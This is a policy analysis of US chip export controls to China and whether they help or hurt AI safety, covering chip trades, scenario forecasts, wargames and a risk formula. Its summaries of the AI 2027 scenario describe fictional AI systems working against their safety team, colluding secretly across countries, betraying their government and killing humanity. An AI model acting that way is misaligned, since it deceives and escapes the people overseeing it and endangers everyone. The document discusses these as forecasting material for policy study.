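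American leverage will fade as China's own chips improve, but that is more a reason to trade soon than an objection to trading chips. Huawei's published schedule has it matching the H200 in late 2027. The leverage could last beyond that date, because Nvidia's chips are improving too, and the United States could offer a newer model each time Huawei caught up with the last one. A Chinese chip that matched the H200 would also still be hard to get if Huawei can make only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

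Chatham House goes further, arguing that chips are no longer a lasting choke point because smuggling is growing faster than enforcement, better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs, and countries increasingly compete by putting AI to use. It proposes combining chip controls with limits on training compute, restrictions on who can run powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all of these at once would be much harder than evading one. Hsu similarly calls chip denial a "speed bump", because a country can run finished models on weaker chips if it has plenty of them.

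However, a restriction is worth trading if it hurts China enough that Beijing would give something up to end it, even if it doesn't stop China. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the compute of Chinese companies. Hsu's distinction between training and use also matters less for safety than for economics, because a safety agreement would mostly limit the training of the most powerful models, and the best chips matter most for that.

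Chatham House's complaint about Washington's inconsistency is harder to answer, because a government that changes its chip policy every few months can't easily convince anyone that it will keep a promise about chips. The US could guarantee supply, perhaps by delivering spare chips in advance. That would protect China if American policy changed, but it would also make it harder to punish China for cheating. An international agency could help by deciding whether a breach had happened, so that neither government could declare one on its own.

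### Whether Washington would make the trade

Amodei and others who want a lead over China so that American companies can slow down oppose trading chips in an agreement, because selling them would use up that lead.

Selling some of these chips would shorten the US lead by an amount that can be estimated. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had gone to Chinese labs, China's compute would have risen by about 21 per cent. At McGuire's growth rate for frontier training runs, that increase equals about 1.6 months of lead. A government with a seven-month lead might reasonably give up that much of it in exchange for inspections of every large Chinese data centre, but not for another joint statement.

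Trading chips also need not shrink the American lead. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares an old technology only when it has a new one, so the gap stays the same. For chips, this would mean licensing each generation once American developers had moved on to the next. The H200 policy came close to this. The United States held back its newer Blackwell chips but asked for nothing on safety in return for the H200s.

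Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Most people in Congress who have fought for the controls see them as a way to beat China and would regard a trade as surrender. Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of both safety talks and export controls, would not offer chips in a deal for now.

A deal would be more credible if lawmakers approved it. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to want a law rather than a president's promise.

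The AI Overwatch Act would do the reverse. If it passes this winter, its ban on Blackwell-class sales will last until at least mid-2028. Huawei plans to have its own equivalent of the H200 by then, and the H200 is roughly the best chip a president could still offer under the ban.

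## The chip gap in scenario forecasts and wargames

The size of the compute gap between the United States and China partly determines what Washington could get for its chips and what Beijing would do without them. Several groups have tried to work out the consequences by writing detailed scenarios of the next few years, and others have run wargames in which players act out similar events. Both start from a guess about how much compute each side has.

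Most of the scenarios follow the same steps. The writer assigns each country a share of the world's compute and decides how much of it the country's best AI project can use. That determines how fast the project can do research, and a difference in research speed builds into a lead measured in months. The lead then affects which choices the characters think they can risk, such as pausing to fix a dangerous model. An error in the assumed compute shares therefore carries through to the ending, even if each scene is believable.

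Careful scenarios can still be informative. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote one that included sweeping controls on AI chips, 14 months before the US government issued its first rules. Many of his other predictions were wrong.

### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by about 2027. It argued that superintelligence would follow quickly, because automated researchers would fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

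Aschenbrenner did not think a chip gap would be enough to hold China back. China could already make fairly advanced chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He thought the American lead depended on securing the labs and building the largest data centres at home.

He wanted that lead to be a year or two, so that the United States could use part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous stage. A lead of a couple of months would leave no margin. Amodei's later rule for pacing follows much the same reasoning.

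### How *AI 2027* spends the American lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips that are three years behind. DeepCent's models are six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese government responds by merging the country's AI research into one project and sending it most of the new chips. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

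By August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's compute, including 20 per cent at OpenBrain. China has 10 per cent, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, which is now two months behind.

A companion essay, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, explains how a country with five times the compute could lead by only a few months. It uses slightly different shares, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China in 2024, and forecasts that they will last through 2027. Many companies share the American chips, so the leading one might have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute. If China put 10 per cent of the world's compute into a single project, the two leading projects would be much closer in compute than the two countries. China's larger supply of researchers would not make up the difference, because their experiments need chips too. In the group's model,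 a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25 times.

A two-month lead matters a lot in the story because AI is doing the research. By September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so two months equal more than eight years of ordinary progress. Then the company's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The main argument against shutting it down is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits into two endings depending on what a committee of executives and officials decides.

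In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. DeepCent falls three months behind, and the Chinese leader, who fears both American power and his own country's AI, offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The American and Chinese AI systems later make a secret bargain with each other, and in 2030 their successor kills everyone.

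In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 for caution. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had sped up research 70-fold, and builds a model whose reasoning people can read but which speeds up research only 20-fold. This narrows the American lead. In November 2027 the president responds by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. By December the lead has gone, but the extra compute lets OpenBrain slowly regain it.

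Both endings of AI 2027 start with the same chips, so the compute gap doesn't explain why the Americans are careful in only one of them. The gap does help them regain the ground they lose by being careful, though less than their fivefold advantage in compute suggests. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150, a difference of only a third. American cyberattacks are also slowing the Chinese project by 40 per cent. The recovery therefore depends on sabotage and a government takeover of rival companies as well as on chips.

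The gap creates risks on the Chinese side. DeepCent suspects that its model has the wrong goals, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick fix that fails. Some game-theory models predict this kind of recklessness from a laggard. When the chips are pooled, Beijing wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss an international regulator and a joint research project, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the inspections. The two countries reach a treaty only in mid-2028, after their superintelligent systems negotiate it, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government in the process.

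The AI Futures Project concluded that a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or the effective surrender of the side that is behind. It would prefer an international agreement to any race, but if there is a race, it thinks enforcing the chip controls matters enormously. With weak enforcement, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected a strong American lead lasting to 2035 and beyond.

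These forecasts depend heavily on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If that doesn't happen until the 2030s, the group thinks China will be in a strong position, because it may by then be making large numbers of its own chips.

### A tie that suits the side behind

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both endings. It describes how an agreement between the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this recommendation Plan A.

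The agreement begins in 2029, when the United States has a significant lead in both AI models and compute. After several alarming models appear, the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would improve its position. In *Executive summary*, an outside blogger's account of the plan, hardlyworking1 points out that a treaty would therefore be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead.

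Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, described how the agreement works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them for years of alignment research. Under the agreement, neither side can use a compute advantage to build a model above the ceiling.

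The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. It also calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Even so, 1.5 per cent of China's compute would be about 27,000 H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.8 million, excluding rented chips. At a third of their theoretical speed, those chips could do a training run of 10^26 calculations in about four months.

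To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them. Fudenberg and Koh group the plan with the sabotage-based deterrence of Hendrycks and colleagues because both use a threat to data centres to keep the two countries cooperating.

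The least believable part of Plan A is that Washington would propose it. In *AI 2027*, a large lead makes Beijing ask for a deal and gives Washington a reason to refuse. In Plan A, the lead still makes Beijing willing, but Washington makes the offer because the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The group behind Plan A itself expects the leading American AI companies to oppose the plan strongly.

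Its members also think the plan is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance at 3 to 15 per cent. A summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. The members estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of reaching an agreement is 10 per cent, the chance of reaching one that works for a decade is about 5 per cent.

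Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the agreement only makes research visible. The scenario leaves the question of which training methods to ban to later bargaining, and in one scene the two presidents shout at and threaten each other until Xi gives way. The side with more power would have more say in such arguments, so an American lead could keep causing resentment under the agreement.

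### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic also presents two scenarios, but they differ in American policy towards China rather than in a choice about safety. In one, Washington tightens the controls and stops most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China can't match a major American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. All the leading labs are American. The lead attracts allies and scientists, discourages aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

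In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and loosens restrictions on chip sales, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts its models to use faster, and its military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure. American chips meet much of the demand inside China, which frees Huawei and Alibaba to build cheap data centres abroad with older chips.

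Neither story includes a loss of control, so nobody has to decide whether to spend the lead on fixing a dangerous model. Anthropic describes the world in 2028 but says little about how Beijing reacts along the way. In its version, a commanding lead deters China, but in the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a similar advantage, fivefold in compute, makes China consider war. Judging which reaction is more likely requires evidence from outside the stories, such as how Beijing has responded to controls so far.

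### What players do in the same situation

Players make the decisions in a game, so they may do things the designer didn't expect. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and more than 100 people gave feedback on the scenario. The group found that the exercises forced it to be much more specific than people usually are when they discuss AI strategy. It used the exercises to improve the scenario, so they don't show how often real leaders would race or slow down.

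Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which participants act as leaders of governments and AI companies. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which often came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's direction. The designers concluded that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries.

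The evidence from these wargames consists of patterns that facilitators noticed, not a count of wins, wars and treaties. People who choose to spend a day on a game about AI risk may also be more interested in cooperation than most officials are.

In the RAND exercise on human-level AI, players who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to develop it gave bolder advice. This suggests that the same chip gap could have very different effects depending on how valuable leaders believe a lead is.

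To isolate the effect of the chip gap, designers would have to run the same game many times and change only the compute shares. CSIS did something similar for a report published in January 2023. It ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times with different assumptions, such as whether American forces could fight from bases in Japan, and found which ones mattered. China failed to conquer the island in most runs but succeeded when Taiwan fought alone.

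Wargaming is harder for AI because nobody knows the basic rules. Military planners have decades of data on how far missiles fly and how often they hit, but there is no comparable data on how much more chips speed up research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, while the AI Futures Project has OpenBrain's research going only a third faster with five times the compute. The two situations aren't identical, because OpenBrain has just switched to a safer model, but an American player would take very different risks depending on which rule the game used.

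Language models could play thousands of rounds for little money, but they are a poor substitute for people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in their individual actions and strategic tendencies.

### Which assumptions have held

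Enough time has passed to check some of the numbers.

| Assumption | 2026 figure | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|
| China has 12 per cent of world compute in mid-2026 (AI Futures Project) | About an eighth, including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | Yes |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind in mid-2026 (AI Futures Project) | Seven months on average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Yes |
| One project uses almost half of China's compute by mid-2026 (AI Futures Project) | Six leading labs compete with each other | No |
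| The top American project has 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the top Chinese one by 2027 (AI Futures Project) | About 3.5 times (Parrack) | Not so far |
| China can compete by mass-producing its own chips (Aschenbrenner) | Huawei makes under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia (Epoch AI) | Not so far |
| The United States has 11 times China's compute if it tightens controls (Anthropic) | About six times, or ten without rented chips (ChinaTalk) | Too early to tell |

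The AI Futures Project forecast China's share of compute and the lead very closely. But it expected China to get its chips through smuggling, older imports and domestic production, whereas renting became the largest source. If the November 2026 rule stopped all renting and nothing replaced it, China's share would fall to about 8 per cent on ChinaTalk's figures, slightly below the scenario's 10 per cent for 2027.

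China has not merged its labs, which matters more. The leading American lab therefore has a larger advantage in chips over each Chinese lab than it does in the scenario, so slowing down should be somewhat less risky. But the gap between American and Chinese models is still about as small as the group predicted, probably because of copying. Beijing could also still pool its chips, as China's leaders do in the scenario when they become frightened.

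No one in these scenarios turns down chips. The Chinese government smuggles them in *AI 2027*, and Chinese companies buy every kind they can get in Anthropic's second scenario. In reality, Beijing left about 600,000 legal H200s in Hong Kong warehouses. Western writers who imagine themselves in Beijing's position may give too much weight to winning the AI race and too little to avoiding dependence on an American supplier.

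Wargames have the same problem if Americans or Europeans play all the Chinese roles. A team playing Beijing can only act on what its members believe about Beijing, so a game in which China gives in or attacks Taiwan is mostly evidence about those beliefs. Chinese players would help, though officials might hide their government's real intentions.

### Why a detailed story is not a probability

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true in full, even though a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that AI progress during 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario. It later explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates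 were somewhat later.

Scenarios and games are better at revealing overlooked options and conflicts. Debates about export controls mostly concern how many chips China has. *AI 2027* draws attention to another way to change the gap, which is for Washington to pool American chips. Pooling could allow a slowdown without taking any more chips from China. But in the story it frightens Beijing as much as tighter controls would, and it gives control of half the world's compute to a small committee, some of whose members start to imagine taking over the world.

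## Which measurable facts decide whether controls help or hurt safety

Scenarios hide their assumptions about chips inside a story. A short formula puts the same assumptions side by side, so that people can argue about them one at a time:

Change in risk = −(months of lead that controls add × share spent on safety × risk removed per month) + (fall in the chance of an agreement × risk an agreement removes) + (added risk from war or the spread of models)

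Risk here means the chance of an AI catastrophe in percentage points, so a negative change means that controls make the world safer. Suppose, for illustration, that controls add nine months to the American lead, developers spend a third of that time on safety, and each month of safety work removes half a point of risk. Controls then lower risk by 1.5 points. If they also cut the chance of an agreement with China by 10 points, and an agreement would remove 15 points of risk, they raise risk by 1.5 points. The two effects cancel, so any added risk from war or the spread of models would make controls harmful on balance.

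### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input (starting value) | Lower value | Change in risk | Higher value | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of lead added (9) | 3 | +1.0 | 18 | −1.5 |
| Share spent on safety (a third) | a tenth | +1.05 | two-thirds | −1.5 |
| Points of risk removed per month (0.5) | 0.1 | +1.2 | 2 | −4.5 |
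| Fall in the chance of an agreement (10 points) | 2 | −1.2 | 20 | +1.5 |
| Points of risk an agreement removes (15) | 5 | −1.0 | 50 | +3.5 |
| Added risk from war or spread (0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The first three inputs multiply, so if any of them is zero, the lead is worth nothing for safety.

Two of the estimates that change the answer most are the risk removed per month and the risk removed by an agreement, but these tend to rise together. Someone who thinks AI is twice as dangerous would probably double both, and the answer would still be a tie. The level of danger from AI therefore matters less than people might expect in deciding whether controls help or hurt safety.

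At half a point of risk a month, an agreement that removes 15 points does as much as 30 months of safety work. A 10-point fall in the chance of that agreement therefore loses three months on average, the same as the controls gain. If the agreement would have been a one-year pause, the same fall loses only 1.2 months. If it would have been the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the fall loses 12 months, and the controls do more harm than good.

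Most of the inputs have some observable counterpart:

| Input | What to measure | What would favour controls |
|---|---|---|
| Months of lead added | Chinese labs' training compute and model lag before and after a rule change | Compute falls and the lag grows |
| Whether a ban withholds anything | Chinese purchases when Washington allows sales | Chinese companies buy all they can |
| Share spent on safety | Leading labs' recorded delays | Delays grow as the lead grows |
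| Risk removed per month | Safety results gained per month of delay | Models do better on the same safety tests after a delay |
| Chance of an agreement | Timing of talks against rule changes, and forecasts | Talks continue and produce commitments |
| War or spread | Military moves and open-weight releases after a rule change | No escalation, and later releases of dangerous models |

### How many months the controls add

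The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the best test so far, but estimates of the American lead at the start differ. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. In June 2026, 78 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus expected the American lead on 1 January 2027 to be between 1.85 and 2.31 months, depending on the benchmark. Anyone testing the rule should choose a measure beforehand and keep to it.

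Compute is nearly as hard to count. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The ratio depends on which number format the calculation uses for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At McGuire's growth rate for training runs, the difference between 21 and 49 equals about seven months of growth, as long as the whole lead that Epoch AI measures.

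A lag can also have other causes. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that both export controls and a shortage of capital limit the compute of Chinese labs, especially start-ups. The useful figure is therefore the change in the lag after a rule. Even that is ambiguous this time, because Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation a month before the rule took effect. If Chinese models fall behind while their training compute holds steady, the defences are the more likely reason.

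*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the possible effects of hardware limits. It starts with the Chinese frontier six months behind the American one and getting 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, so China would need 12 months to catch up if American developers stopped completely. Halving the growth of China's research capacity adds 1.3 months to that time, cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the rate of copying adds 2.9.

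Nine months therefore looks optimistic. By a simpler formula in the same paper, reaching nine months through slower Chinese research alone would require slowing it by about three-quarters, though years of slower research would also widen the gap before a pause began. The historical record isn't encouraging either. Abiri cites a Hoover Institution review of studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology.

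The effect of banning a chip depends on whether China would have bought it. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would shorten the American lead by about 2.5 months, based on McGuire's growth rate and ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* reported that no H200s had reached Chinese companies by mid-May, although Washington had approved sales to ten of them. Deliveries stayed small after that. Banning chips that Beijing won't let in adds almost nothing to the lead. IFP replies that any chips China did accept would add to its compute and not replace Huawei's, because Huawei can't meet demand and Beijing would keep requiring some buyers to use domestic chips.

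### How much of the lead goes to safety, and what a month is worth

The recorded delays are short. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, Anthropic's postponed training run and its 14-day wait add up to roughly 17 days, or 8 per cent of a seven-month lead. If developers spent 8 per cent of nine extra months on such delays, the gain in the illustration would fall from 1.5 points to less than 0.4. Measuring this share would require companies to report when they planned to start each training run, when they started it and what their researchers and chips did in between.

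Estimates of how much risk a month removes are higher than the illustration's half a point. *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) use the same model of a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In that model, a month of safety research at the normal level reduces all later danger by about 8 per cent. Waiting also adds a month of exposure to existing systems, but the risk from that is small at the start. If the overall risk is 75 per cent, the first month of a pause removes about 2.9 points.

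The same formula gives smaller benefits when the overall risk is lower, assuming that safety research stays equally productive.

| Overall risk of catastrophe | Risk removed by the first month of a pause |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points |
| 15% | 1.2 points |
| 6% | 0.5 points |

The 15 per cent row uses Roussel and colleagues' figure for the risk of racing, which they based on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. In the largest, with more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. The illustration's half a point therefore fits someone who thinks the danger is fairly low, or who thinks it is high but barely reduced by a month of research.

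The 8 per cent is the least well-supported number here. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a particular safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and no experiment supports it. Outside evaluators could start to replace this estimate with evidence by running the same tests for deception and sabotage on a company's models before and after a delay. A good result would be encouraging but not decisive, because tests can miss dangers that appear only in stronger systems.

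How a developer uses its lead also matters. In Gan's model, the risk is 80 per cent if both countries race. Requiring American researchers to work with a model from some months earlier raises it to 87 per cent. The rule slows the United States mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives the Chinese frontier time to catch up. Spending 5 per cent of compute on capabilities and 25 per cent on safety throughout lowers the risk to 41 per cent. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the rule requiring older models, though it is much shorter, and Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days comes closer to it. Using part of the lead for caution can therefore increase the risk if a company does so late and China keeps going.

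### Whether controls cost an agreement, and what it would be worth

Controls can lower the chance of the United States and China agreeing to limit frontier AI development by 10 percentage points only if that chance starts at 10 per cent or higher. In June 2026, 49 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of such an agreement before 2029 at 9 per cent. That estimate already accounted for existing controls, so tighter ones could lower it by at most nine points. The total effect of controls could be larger if the existing ones had already reduced the chance.

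Forecasts for later dates give a higher chance of a treaty, so controls have more room to reduce it. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covered any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, which is an easier condition to meet. In July 2025 the forecast was 19 per cent by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. In August, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16 per cent by 2030 and 25 per cent by 2035. A forecast that can move by five points in about a month is poorly suited to detecting a 10-point effect of chip policy.

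The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, though Brandt and Segal call it a dim prospect. More than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If the respondents are right, the chance of an agreement depends more on accidents than on chips, and controls probably reduce it by less than 10 points.

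The timing of talks is the more direct measure, and so far it suggests that controls have little effect on whether talks happen. It is only weak evidence of whether China would have accepted real limits.

In Gan's model, controls could also make an agreement easier to keep. If both countries pause, inspectors have to find any secret project before it overtakes the other side's frozen frontier. At the start of the pause, overtaking would take the follower 12 months, but both countries keep installing chips, so after two years it would take only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and didn't rely on copying, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would never be worth starting. Keeping chips from China before a deal would give inspectors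 more time.

Controls could also shorten an agreement by increasing the share of strategic control the leader expects to win in a race. Gan's example starts with two countries that would each expect to end up with half. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from the deal and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last 10.8 months. At 60 per cent, it would last 2.9 months. Controls probably have both effects at once, but Gan varies them separately, so it is unclear whether controls would lengthen or shorten an agreement overall.

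An agreement's value also depends on what the United States would do without one. The risk is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the United States alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. So a 12-month agreement lowers the risk by 53 points if the United States would otherwise race, but by only two if it would otherwise pause alone. A 24-month pause by both lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and the United States couldn't match that alone without being overtaken.

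All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes the period of rapid development, for example because it can then defend against the other's AI. If the second country continues its own rapid development and remains dangerous, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent. No available test can settle which assumption is right, and the answer affects the value of a lead as much as the value of an agreement.

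### War and the spread of models

The last term can decide the answer even when it is small. If the other two cancel, even a 1-in-200 added chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe makes controls harmful. Brundage and Werner think the danger depends partly on how the United States presents its lead. They argue that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They also think Beijing could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could, which would undo part of the lead.

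The spread of models can be measured by how long a Chinese lab takes to release an open-weight model as capable as the best closed one. In 2026 the lag in cybersecurity was about five months. If the lag grows after the November rule, that counts in favour of controls.

### Where each camp sits

No camp has published its own numbers for this formula. Those in the table are illustrations chosen to fit what each has argued.

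| View | Months added | Share spent | Points removed per month | Chance of agreement | Points an agreement removes | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead buys caution and bargaining power | 12 | half | 1 | up 5 points | 15 | −6.75 |
| Controls block cooperation | 3 | a third | 0.5 | down 15 points | 30 | +4.0 |
| Only an agreement can prevent disaster | 9 | a third | 0.1 | down 2 points | 80 | +1.3 |
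| Selling chips keeps China behind | −3 | a third | 0.5 | no change | 15 | +0.5 |

Anthropic holds the first view and calls the controls "incredibly successful". Its case depends most on the share spent, and its own record on that is limited. Triolo's argument is closest to the second view.

The third view fits *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI paper that calls a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk of an AI takeover. On this view, a lead of months hardly matters, and a policy is good if it makes a halt even slightly more likely. Someone who holds this view could still support controls that help inspectors. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that tags for tracking chips would help stop smuggling and also help monitor an international pause.

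Nvidia's allies in the White House hold the fourth view. In *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, officials told Semafor that licensed sales would keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind and "hooked" on American technology. The minus sign in the table means that, on this view, controls eventually shorten the US lead by speeding up China's development of its own chips. Chinese purchases are the obvious test of this view, and so far they have counted against it.

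Some people want to keep controls now so that chips can be traded later for safety commitments. Selling the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have shortened the US lead by about 1.6 months. In the original illustration, that adds 0.27 points of risk, so the sale would have been worthwhile if it had raised the chance of an agreement by 1.8 points.

The formula doesn't capture the views of China hawks well. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes American policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", and a country that followed this policy literally would use none of its lead for caution. The formula also leaves out the hawks' main concern, a world in which China wins. Including it would require another term, the reduction in the chance of a Chinese victory multiplied by how bad that victory would be.

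### Short and long timelines

The date when superintelligence arrives affects nearly every input to this calculation. If it arrives in 2028, new controls have little time to widen the lead, but each month of safety work is very valuable, and an agreement is already unlikely, so controls can't reduce its chances by much. In that case, if controls add three months to the lead and half of that time goes to safety work that lowers the risk by two percentage points a month, the risk falls by three points. If controls also make an agreement five points less likely, and an agreement would have lowered the risk by 15 points, that adds back 0.75 points, for a net reduction of 2.25 points.

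If very powerful AI arrives in the late 2030s, China will probably have many more chips of its own. Alexander reports that Chinese planners expect to take about ten years to catch up in chips, and Brundage and Werner think the controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. The 350 experts split almost evenly on whether the ability to build frontier AI would remain with a few actors in 2035 (46 per cent) or spread to dozens (54 per cent), and a lead is harder to keep if that ability spreads. An extra month of safety work also matters less after a decade of research. If the controls add three months to the lead, a third of that time goes to safety, and each month of safety work lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the added time lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If the controls also cut the chance of an agreement by 10 points, and an agreement would lower the risk by 15 points, that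 adds 1.5 points, for a net increase of 1.4 points.

Longer timelines don't always count against controls, though. A government that refuses to negotiate in 2027 might change its mind by 2032, so any damage controls do to the chances of an agreement could be temporary. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that longer timelines leave more time to train researchers and raise money for safety but give authoritarian governments such as China's more influence over the future, while shorter timelines make it more likely that a small group seizes extreme power. Anyone who weighs those outcomes heavily would want a larger American lead if timelines are long and more limits on American developers if they are short.
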